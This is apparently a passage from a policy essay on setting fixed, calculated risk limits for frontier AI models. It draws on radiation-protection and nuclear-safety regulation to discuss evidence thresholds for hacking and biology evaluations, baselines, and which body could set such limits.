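Using the highest result avoids having to choose weights. It also prevents a low score in one area from offsetting a dangerously high score in another, as a weighted average would allow. Toh and Jain likewise assign a system to the strictest category that any of their four criteria indicates. The drawback of using the highest result is that one faulty test could push a harmless model over the limit.

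The reference user corresponds to the ICRP's Reference Person, but a single reference user is unlikely to be enough. Harrison and colleagues consider it normally sufficient to calculate public doses for a one-year-old, a ten-year-old and an adult. A regulator could similarly calculate for a novice, a moderately skilled person and an expert, and apply the limit to each.

The rule on uncertainty determines who benefits from weak evidence. If a model fails ten attempts out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, so ten failures would not be enough under the rule in the table. The developer would need 59 failures in a row on each network. At $168 an attempt, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK's Zero Energy network, this would cost about $10,000 per network, though a model that kept failing would probably cost more per attempt. Reducing this kind of uncertainty is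 cheap for hacking but much more expensive for biology. In trials that Anterola and colleagues describe, Anthropic had set a warning level at double the score people achieved without AI. Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores by a factor of 1.97, but Anthropic gave no confidence interval, so the true effect could have been above or below 2. A larger trial would take months.

The safety margin has to cover progress until the next test. Success rates on a whole attack can jump from one model to the next, so it would be safer to measure the margin in steps completed.

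An expiry date forces the regulator to replace old tests. The regulator could instead define the limit relative to the best current models, so that it updates automatically. Brundage and colleagues do this when they define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. That is a reasonable way to decide whom to audit, though they note that a slowdown in progress would change how many systems the definition covers. A relative limit would be a poor safeguard against harm, because it would rise as models became more dangerous.

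The choice of baseline can have the same effect. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many developers measure only the risk a model adds to what is already available. If ten successive models each add 10% to the existing risk, each looks acceptable, but the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level. A calculated limit would need a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year.

Consequences should depend on how reliable the calculation is. British nuclear regulation, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable, which leaves a hundredfold range between them. An AI regulator could ban a model only when even the most favourable assumptions put it over the limit, and require more safeguards when the assumptions determine whether it exceeds the limit.

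### Who could play the ICRP's part

No such body exists for AI. In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues noted that nobody had published a single authoritative set of thresholds, although governments had asked for one at the Seoul summit in 2024. Anterola and colleagues found no institution that could enforce a common limit either. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard that all companies share. Anterola and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for AI developers, or a successor to the Californian law, might eventually provide a way to enforce one.

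Toh and Jain consider three candidates. Companies could classify their own systems, which is fast but unverified. Legislators could write the thresholds into law, which carries authority but is slow. Toh and Jain recommend the third, an independent body that would work with national AI safety institutes and publish criteria and the evidence each category requires. Their model is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives a reason to rule out self-classification, citing an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that rules may achieve little when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered.

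The ICRP's influence on national laws suggests that such a body could start without legal power. National AI institutes such as the UK's could agree on shared tests for hacking now. Agreeing on tests for biology would take longer, but a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is already working on risk assessment for the EU AI Act, with SaferAI leading the consortium's work on risk models.

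Three features of the ICRP would be hard to copy. It can take decades over a revision, while an AI body would have to replace its tests every few months. That would require permanent staff and access to unreleased models. The ICRP can also publish everything it relies on, but an AI body would have to keep its test questions secret. Outsiders therefore could not fully check its results, though a second institute could repeat the tests. Finally, the ICRP can draw on UNSCEAR's independent review of the evidence. The nearest equivalent for AI would need much better records of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposes requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, as in cybersecurity.

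A scientific body can say that one arrangement for releasing a model would probably cause ten times as much damage as another, but people who answer to voters should decide whether either amount is acceptable and set the limit accordingly. In the industries that Özcan compared with AI, government agencies commonly make this decision by weighing the risk against the benefits, and inspectors then check repeatedly that companies comply.
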